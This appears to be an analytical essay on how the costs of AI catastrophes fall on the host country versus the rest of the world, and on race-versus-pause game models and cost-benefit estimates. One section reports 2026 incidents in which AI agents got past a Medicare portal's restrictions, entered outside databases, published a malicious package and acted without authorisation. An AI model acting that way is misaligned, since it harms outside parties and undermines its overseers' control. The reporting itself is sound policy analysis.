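AI could help start a war if it gave commanders a false warning or left them too little time to check a true one. Most deaths in a conventional war would occur in the countries that fought it, and a host country with a large army and many allies would probably be one of those countries. A nuclear war could also kill people far away by ruining harvests.

*Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) models what happens when smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war blocks sunlight. In the smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan kills 27 million people directly, and 255 million lack food two years later. With larger weapons, the same war could kill more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion. The model assumes countries stop trading food, so grain exporters can keep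 their grain and feed people instead of livestock, while importers starve.

A country's share of the total harm can be small even if its whole population dies. If every American died in the war with Russia, Americans would still make up less than 7% of the dead.

The places most likely to cope with such a catastrophe do not build frontier AI. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) compared 38 island countries on 13 factors, including food production, energy and manufacturing. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. Australia grows far more food than it needs, but its military ties to the United States could make it a target. New Zealand imports its fuel and many of its spare parts.

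The climate results are also disputed. In 2018, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional nuclear exchange and found that too little smoke rose high enough to cool the climate for long. If they are right, a regional war would do much less harm to distant countries.

### Economic collapse

AI could cause an economic collapse if many companies relied on the same system and it failed, or if automated trading and lending went wrong everywhere at once. The heaviest users of AI would suffer the first losses.

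A small example is the faulty software update that the American security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's count. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. China was mostly unaffected because few Chinese companies used CrowdStrike. The harm from a frontier AI failure could also fall mostly on the countries that use the technology most, and two thirds of Anthropic's revenue comes from the United States. After the CrowdStrike failure, engineers repaired most of the computers within days, and companies had staff who knew how to work without them for a while. A company that has handed most of its work to AI may no longer have such staff.

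In a longer crisis, losses spread through trade and credit. The financial crisis of 2008 began with American mortgages, but in 2009 output fell more in Germany (over 5%) than in the United States (about 2.6%). Poor countries lost much less money, but more people may have died there. *How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa as a Result of the Global Financial Crisis?* (Friedman and Schady, 2009) projected 30,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. The projection was based on how earlier falls in income had affected infants, so the actual toll is uncertain.

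The host country also influenced who got help in the 2008 financial crisis. The US Federal Reserve offered emergency dollar loans to 14 foreign central banks, including those of Brazil and South Korea, but most countries were left out. The Federal Reserve knew how to create more dollars, but there may be nobody who knows how to repair a failed AI system quickly.

### A loss of control that people later contain

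Containing AI agents that have escaped control requires finding and shutting down the computers they run on. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the US government could act quickly. It would also have a strong reason to, because many of the agents would probably be running in American data centres. Other governments would have to ask for help, and shutting down the data centres might cut off AI services that their hospitals and companies need.

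The AI incidents of 2026 caused little damage, but they are evidence of how people in other countries find out about such incidents. The Medicare case is the best documented. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The model got past the portal's restrictions, read non-public files and wrote files to the server. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, and called the impact "relatively minor".

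Both OpenAI and the Australian government were slow to pass on news of the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents released by an Australian minister. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The team emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

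A duty to notify immediately would have shortened the delay by about a month. Most of the delay came earlier, while OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company said it learned of the breach only in August. The Australian government hadn't noticed either, and *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes gaps in the country's cyber defences. Australia is rich and has a capable signals intelligence agency. A poorer country's government might never have found out unless OpenAI told it.

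Anthropic's models also entered outside systems during tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three cases that the company disclosed in July. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic began looking for such cases two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth case from January that the company didn't find until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious, and notified everyone affected.

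The tester can also be a foreign government. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the institute itself reported the incident.

Nobody suffered large losses in these cases, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the harm from a serious loss of control would fall on the host country. But they do suggest that the first foreign victims would have to rely on the developer to discover and explain the problem.

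After a catastrophe, compensation could shift some of the cost back to the host country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts cross-border AI harms by complexity and by how quickly someone must respond. Insurers can handle simple cases with an identifiable victim, such as a chatbot's false claim that an Australian mayor took part in a bribery scandal, but even then it can be unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction and which country's law applies. A sudden attack on infrastructure in many countries is far harder to handle, because governments under pressure tend to act alone. Countries with weak courts and insurance markets are the least likely to recover their losses.

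Political weight also helps, and few small, poor countries could expect the response Australia got from OpenAI. Albanese spoke to Sam Altman on the day the breach became public. OpenAI apologised within a week and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences.

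### Who gets defensive AI first

A model that finds software flaws lets its users repair them before an attacker can exploit them. Countries that get such models late are exposed for longer, so the order in which developers and governments grant access affects whom the next attack harms.

Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities, to about 200 organisations, including the US government. In June, the Commerce Department issued an export order that covered all foreign nationals. Some early testers kept the preview afterwards, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks after the order, the US government allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American companies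 again, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

So the host country's own agencies and companies got access first, sometimes along with foreign organizations. Britain's institute was testing Mythos 5 by early August. Verified security teams in the American public sector can now use the newer Mythos 5.2 on government cloud servers, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

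It is less clear how many foreign banks had early access, but their regulators considered them exposed. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported that in July the European Central Bank told banks to close AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by 31 October. The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, so an attack on banks in Europe would hurt American shareholders too.

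Early access for Americans also protects foreigners who use the same software. If an American bank finds a flaw in Windows and Microsoft repairs it, a bank in Nairobi can install the same update. The update protects only those who install it. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had published a fix for one of the flaws that the malware exploited. Systems that a government built for itself, such as a tax database, don't benefit, because no foreign company will check them.

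How much a head start matters depends on when attackers get equally capable models. In the interview with Reed, Leicht said that a lead of a few months in cyber capabilities alone had a "somewhat limited" effect for now, but that Europeans were right to be alarmed. They would be in most danger if attackers could use a stolen or open-weight model while the best defensive models were still restricted to Americans.

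### How large the host's share might be

The figures below are rough inferences for the United States from the cases above, with every death counted equally. The rows for monetary losses are based on the assumption that the US share of losses is at least as large as its share of world output.

| Catastrophe | Unit | American share of losses | Main reason it could be higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
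| Cyberattack that destroys data | Money | 25–60% | Higher if attackers or faulty agents mainly hit large companies |
| Severe pandemic | Deaths | 1–6% | Lower if it kills young people and rich countries get vaccines first |
| Nuclear war | Deaths | 0–7% | Close to zero if the war is regional and food exporters keep their grain |
| Economic collapse | Money | 25–50% | Higher if American companies depend most on the AI that fails |
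| Loss of control, later contained | Money | 25–60% | Lower if containment protects American systems first |

If a host receives half of the gains and worries mainly about a failure of commercial AI, from which it might suffer half the damage, it would thus have little reason to go faster than is best for the world. In the earlier model, it would choose a speed of 0.5, compared with about 0.91 if it expected to suffer only 5% of the damage.

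A government faces all of these dangers at once, and its overall harm share depends most on those with the largest expected losses. Suppose deaths and money could be measured on a single scale, and pandemics accounted for 90 of 100 units of expected harm and cyberattacks for the other 10. If the host suffered 5% of the pandemic harm and half of the cyberattack harm, its overall share would be 9.5%. Heavy use of AI at home would make the host careful about cyberattacks but barely change its incentive to prevent pandemics, which would kill the most people abroad.

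## What each country stands to lose from human extinction

If AI killed everyone, the United States would lose its whole population, which gives its government a strong reason for caution. But Americans would make up only about 4% of the dead, so other countries would bear most of the loss.

### A total loss and a small share

In the speed model, expected world harm at full speed (H) was 100, the same as world gains. Extinction would be far worse, so suppose H is 10,000, which could represent a one-in-ten chance of losing 100,000. The host still gets half of the gains, and its harm share is now its share of the world's people, 0.04. Its preferred speed is

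x = 50/(50 + 400) ≈ 0.11,

while the best speed for the world is

x = 100/(100 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01.

The host preferred 0.83 when the catastrophe was smaller, so it now needs to be very cautious for its own sake. A larger loss lowers the value the host prefers, and a smaller share of that loss raises it. If H had risen to 10,000 and the harm share had stayed at 0.1, the host would choose about 0.05. If only the share had fallen, it would choose 0.93.

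Harm grows with the square of speed, so even the small remaining gap between the host's speed of 0.11 and the world's best speed of 0.01 makes expected harm about 126 times as high. As H grows, the host's speed approaches but never exceeds b/d times the best speed for the world, or 12.5 times here. If full speed means a one-in-ten chance of extinction, the host accepts a chance of about one in 800, compared with one in 100,000 under the best policy for the world. By choosing 0.11, the host gains 4.6 and everyone else loses 108. With the lesser catastrophe, the host gained 6.7 and everyone else lost 28.9, so other countries now have more reason to pay the host to slow down, and the host would accept a smaller payment.

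A strategic prize also matters more than it did before, because the host is no longer close to full speed.

| Case | Host's preferred speed | World's best speed | Expected world harm at the host's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser catastrophe (H = 100, d = 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 69 |
| Extinction (H = 10,000, d = 0.04) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 123 |
| Extinction, with a strategic prize of 100 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 744 |
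| Extinction, with a strategic prize of 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 5,244 |

A government that expects AI to bring military dominance may run a large risk of human extinction even if it understands the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

### A cost-benefit test for the United States

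In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley asked how much the US government should spend if it applied its usual methods and counted only American lives. They considered nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, which includes extinction but also disasters that billions survive. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century, with AI contributing the most. If the risk is constant over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

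American agencies put a price on safety with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, then together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley apply that method to a package of measures such as vaccine research, better detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research:

1. They assume that the package cuts the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
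2. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

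The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. Assuming a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

AI accounts for at most $10 billion of that cost, and pandemic defences for most of the rest. Even on the conservative assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. American self-interest therefore easily justifies more safety research. Pacing would have to cut the risk by more, because slower AI would cost more. If a year's delay cost Americans $1 trillion, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.15 percentage points to pay for itself.

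Shulman and Thornley also imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the conservative assumptions, the United States wouldn't pay for it alone, because it would get only $646 billion of benefit. A coalition that split the cost would pay for it. If the United States paid a quarter, it would get the same benefit for $250 billion.

The same method gives a rough dollar estimate of the gap between national and global interests. Suppose lives outside the United States are worth an average of $1 million each. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points is then worth about $3.1 trillion to the world, so any measure that costs between $0.65 trillion and $3.1 trillion is worthwhile for the world but too expensive for the United States alone. If the catastrophe were certain to kill everyone, the American benefit would rise to about $1.2 trillion, and the United States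 would fund the $1 trillion measure alone. Some more expensive measures would still require a coalition.

Governments have sometimes counted harm to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included it in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions. In the speed model with extinction, a host that valued foreigners a tenth as much as its own citizens would reduce its speed from 0.11 to 0.04, and expected world harm would fall from 123 to 15.

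### Doubts about the figures

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, but Shulman and Thornley argue that the estimates don't have to be accurate. On their conservative valuation, the package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in one of every 1,600 possible futures. They think it would do so in at least one in 1,000. That figure is plausible, but they don't defend it in detail, and someone who thinks an AI disaster is practically impossible, or that safety research achieves nothing, can reasonably reject it.

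The central case in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, a selfish United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

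Another doubt is whether the value of a statistical life applies here, since economists derive it from small risks, such as the extra pay for a dangerous job. The package changes each American's risk by only about one in 18,000 a year, well within the range where the figure makes sense. The figure is less reliable for larger changes. Valuing all 330 million American lives at $7 million each gives $2,310 trillion, around 80 times annual American output, which nobody could pay. Even removing a 1% risk of death, at $10 million per life, is worth $100,000 to each American, more than GDP per person. Jones's model allows for this, since each further dollar of spending is a greater sacrifice as people have less left to live on.

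The result can also depend on the value assigned to a year of healthy life. If that value is $100,000, Shulman and Thornley's package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold researchers often use for medical treatments, it would be worth less than it costs. Shulman and Thornley argue that this threshold is outdated and never had a principled basis.

*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) argues that decisions about separate catastrophes depend on one another, so a government can't judge each measure on its own. For example, preventing an AI disaster is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill the same people anyway.

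Political leaders may not act even when the benefits outweigh the costs. Shulman and Thornley concede that working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest, because whoever does it bears much of the burden and gets little of the benefit. They put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and worldwide spending to reduce catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year when they wrote. Such low spending suggests that a large national stake doesn't produce much caution by itself. Shulman and Thornley hope campaigners can change this, since US agencies already use cost-benefit analysis for major regulations, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. A government therefore has reason to act even if it doesn't care about distant generations, as long as it looks beyond the next election.

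Small countries have a different reason to do little. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile if

ξ × T × WTP > 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to remove that risk, measured in years of GDP. For the United States, this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. A country with an economy a tenth as large can buy only about a tenth as much safety with a year's GDP, so its result is 0.3 and it should spend nothing on its own, although each of its citizens is in as much danger as each American. This free-riding does limited harm as long as the largest countries act, because they also host the developers. But it leaves less money for measures that only a coalition would fund, including any payment to the host for slowing down.

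### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

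(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting is often better than launching at once, because safety research can reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people face a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and safety work cuts the risk at a rate r. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

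(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. The world should wait about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, eight months if it starts at 20%, and not at all if it starts at 5%. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is about 3%, because a short wait reduces the risk much more. People who discount the future or dislike gambling with their lives should generally wait longer.

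Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have built such a system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. In many scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Bostrom makes no policy recommendation and warns that a badly designed pause could push development into less cooperative countries.

Economic growth alone justifies much less extinction risk than growth combined with lower death rates. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated the largest one-time chance of extinction that a society should accept in return for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The limit was 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Even unlimited consumption raised those figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI also halved death rates, they rose to 29% and 26.5%, because extra years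 of life don't lose value in the same way.

These arguments favour more speed, but they needn't widen the gap between national and global interests. If AI medicine reached everyone, each country would receive longer lives in proportion to its population. If longer lives add 5,000 to world gains in the speed model with extinction, and the host gets 4% of that, the host's preferred speed rises from 0.11 to 0.38 and the world's from 0.01 to 0.34. The gap between them narrows from 0.10 to 0.04. It would be wider if the host's citizens got the treatments first, and Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more.

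Poorer countries could even want AI development to move faster than the host country does. Jones points out that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and should accept larger gambles to get it. Bostrom similarly expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch. Both arguments apply only if the benefits reach these people, so a poor country that expects to share the danger but few of the benefits has no reason to hurry.

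Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Haggstrom is 58 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, so not everyone who is getting older wants AI to accelerate. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out people not yet born, whose lives extinction would prevent. In Jones's spending model, valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. But future generations would live in every country, so counting them raises each country's stake without much changing its share of the total loss.

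### When one country would act alone

Preventing a large enough catastrophe can be worthwhile for a single country, even if that country receives only a small share of the global benefit. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly cause human extinction in 25 years. One successful mission would save everyone, and Barrett argues that a single country would gain enough to pay for it alone.

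The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart estimated that a deflection mission might cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to *To Deflect Killer Asteroids, Humanity Must Work Together*. If the United States values each life at $7 million, a $1 billion mission would be worthwhile for it even if the chance of impact were one in 2 million. A country of 5 million people that valued each life at $2 million should pay for the mission if the chance were one in 10,000 and it had the rockets. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) thinks the United States could realistically deal with such a threat on its own.

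Some AI safety work resembles asteroid defence. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to keep AI systems under control, nobody else has to discover it. But every developer of dangerous systems would have to use the method, which makes AI more like smallpox, which Barrett contrasts with asteroids. The world eradicated smallpox only after stopping transmission in every country, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

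Slowing AI also differs from deflecting an asteroid in that it might shrink a country's industry or leave it weaker than its rivals. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses goods that one state can supply alone separately from agreements on what states ought not to do, and pacing AI seems to belong with the agreements.

A country can reduce the risk of extinction by being cautious, even when a rival is dangerous. Suppose two countries each have an independent 10% chance of causing extinction, so the total risk is 19%. If one cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls by 8.1 points to 10.9%. That is almost as much as the 9 points it would achieve if it were the only country developing AI. Its caution would achieve little only if the rival were likely to cause extinction anyway. With a rival risk of 80%, the same effort would cut the total by 1.8 points. These figures assume that the rival's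 behaviour stays the same. A rival that sped up in response could cancel out the benefit.

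## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains rival states

A rival that also expects to suffer from an AI catastrophe has its own reason to hold back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis replied, "I think so", and Amodei said, "I would prefer that." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such a pause is so hard to arrange.

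Two rival governments could be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing the gains from frontier AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause means little without enforcement. In a stag hunt, each government prefers restraint if the other is restrained, so both mainly need reassurance that the other will hold back.

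### When pausing beats building alone

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, describes a game between two states that can each build superintelligence or pause. The winner gains W and the loser loses W. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both states lose D. Each state has an even chance of winning if both build, and both get zero if neither does.

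A state that builds while its rival pauses can expect

(1 − q)W − qD.

It prefers to pause if this is less than zero, which means

q > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

If the rival builds, a state that pauses expects −(1 − q)W − qD. A state that also builds expects −qD, because its chances of winning and losing balance out. Building is therefore better by (1 − q)W, however bad the catastrophe would be, unless catastrophe is certain.

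With W = 10 and D = 90, one state's payoffs are:

| Outcome | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, each state does better by building whatever its rival does, so the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 20%, each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to build if its rival builds, which makes the situation a stag hunt.

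The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash. He argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but that building superintelligence already amounts to using it. He added that a country that has held back can't retaliate once its rival succeeds. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this game, the threshold is that high only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

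A stag hunt can still end in a race if the two sides don't trust each other. If a state thinks its rival will pause with probability p, it should pause when

p > (1 − q)W/(qD).

If D is nine times W, a state needs to be about 90% sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too when the risk is 11%, but only 44% sure when the risk is 20%. A pause is therefore possible but fragile when the risk is just above the threshold.

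Fear of losing also raises how much a state must trust its rival before it pauses. Aschenbrenner doubted that any treaty would hold, because a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently. Such fears don't change the 10% threshold, since a state can't lose the race to a rival that pauses. But if defeat were as bad as extinction, a loss of 90 instead of 10, a state facing a 20% risk would have to be 80% sure that its rival would pause.

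The game also leaves out gains that both countries would share, such as new medicines. If successful AI brought each country another 10, no matter which one built it, the threshold would rise from 10% to 18%.

### Careful and accelerated development

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same two games when countries choose between careful and accelerated development instead of between building and stopping. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from the extra danger. Racing is a prisoner's dilemma if

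(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Mutual care is also stable if the expected cost c is larger than the left-hand side. For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40 and the careful country has a 30% chance of winning, c must exceed 12.

In a version of the game with many rounds, AGI may or may not arrive in each one, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably far off and careful development yields large benefits. It becomes harder as AGI approaches, because countries have less time to enjoy those earnings or to punish a country that breaks an agreement. Root (2026) similarly found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

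### The claim that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate a race, also make the race extremely dangerous.

If China believed that an American project would end its ability to defend itself, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If China could steal the model, it would have less reason to attack, but the United States would lose its lead. An AI able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous system to lose control of, and the sudden progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overpower the rest of their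 country, which might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They infer that even quite unreliable methods of checking compliance could support an agreement.

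These numbers are illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They also describe a case in which a state that cares about survival builds superintelligence anyway. In that case, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance of China building it if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse that decision.

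### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Its author, David Tan, considers a race already under way, in which two states decide when to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it works safely. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects

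πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects

−(1 − π)D.

The shared loss is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose π is 80%, I is 8 and D is 90. A state wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 10, but it expects an overall gain only if AGI is worth more than 32.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 20, the state that deploys expects to lose 10 and the one that waits expects to lose 18, so each tries to be first. If D doubles to 180, the upper end rises to 55 while the lower end stays at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

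In Tan's race, a state that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's AI fails. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that doesn't strike first can hope to avoid war.

The first of Tan's two remedies is private liability. A developer would have to put up money before deployment, since nobody could collect damages after extinction, and would forfeit the money by deploying without an independent safety certificate. A liability of 2D would make the leader count the losses of both states, and in the example it would delay deployment until AGI was worth 55. Tan concedes that nobody could afford such a sum. A liability of 30 would raise the value at which the leader deploys from 10 to 17.5, but no authority could impose even that on both the United States and China.

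The second remedy is to share the prize, as in the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied. In the example, giving the follower about 41% of the prize would delay deployment as much as the full liability would. The required share rises towards half as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would slow the race by warning people of a larger one. If the warning only convinced governments that D was larger, it would indeed change nothing in this model. But it might also convince them that failure was more likely, which would make the prize less certain. If π fell from 80% to 50%, a state would wait until AGI was worth 16 instead of 10. The effect could be much greater before a race begins. In the essay's game, raising the perceived risk from 5% to 20% turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

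### What a pause changes

Tan's cancellation also occurs in the essay's game when the rival builds, because a state then faces the loss of qD whether it builds or pauses. If the rival pauses, the state can avoid that loss by pausing too. The two results therefore agree when the rival is certain to build. They differ because Tan assumes the rival will deploy, while in the essay's game it might pause.

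Even a rival that will certainly build doesn't make the loss cancel if a second builder adds danger. The essay rules this out by assuming that the first superintelligence stops any later one from doing harm. Suppose instead that each project has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two projects, the total risk is 36%. Keeping W at 10 and D at 90, a state facing a rival that builds can expect

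- −32.4 if it builds too
- −26 if it pauses.

In some races, a state should pause even though its rival will probably win. It should also pause if its rival pauses, so neither state needs to trust the other. In a comment below the essay, its author acknowledges that this can happen if a loser's AI is dangerous too.

A state will pause only if a second project would add enough danger to outweigh the loss of the race. In this example, the second project must raise the risk from 20% to at least 28.9%. If both countries use similar methods, their projects might succeed or fail together, and a second one might raise the risk only to 22%. A state's expected loss would then be 19.8 if it built and 26 if it paused, so it would build.

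How much danger a second project adds depends partly on how decisive an advantage the first superintelligence brings. If the first superintelligence could immediately stop every other project, a second builder would add little risk. If its lead were less decisive, a rival's project could still cause a disaster later, and winning would be worth less. Someone who doubts that AI will bring a decisive advantage therefore has two reasons to expect restraint.

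The danger of a preventive attack also doesn't cancel out between rivals. If China bombed American data centres to stop a project, the United States would suffer more than China, and it could avoid that danger by not having the project. But this reasoning is weaker if both sides build and each expects to win, since neither may then want to risk an attack.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also ask when two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. They compare the cost of losing control, C, with a safe victory worth 1, and assume that the winner's AI has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe if that state raced and no chance if it paused. They describe four "worlds":

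- Safe Harmony: both states pause.
- Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to.
- Subversion: the leading state pauses but the follower races.
- Preemption: both race.

The formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states. Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how hard it is to predict the winner. The winner's advantage is 1 if the loser gets nothing.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
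|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in the world of Trust. More uncertainty favours a pause, just as a less decisive race favoured safety in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

When one state has a clear lead, the follower can be the one that refuses to pause. If σ is 0.1 and one state's capability advantage is 0.2, that state has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike. With C = 2 and a winner's advantage of 1, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, but the follower would race because pausing would leave it little chance of winning. If the two states were equally capable, the same value of C would put both in the world of Trust.

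These thresholds are probably too favourable to a moratorium. A state that pauses in this model can still win, so its pause is closer to very careful development than to a halt. In the first row of the table, a state that pauses against an equally capable racing rival keeps an 18% chance of winning, and the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If pausing meant stopping, the essay's formula would apply, and at a risk of 15% a mutual pause would be stable only if C was at least 5.7.

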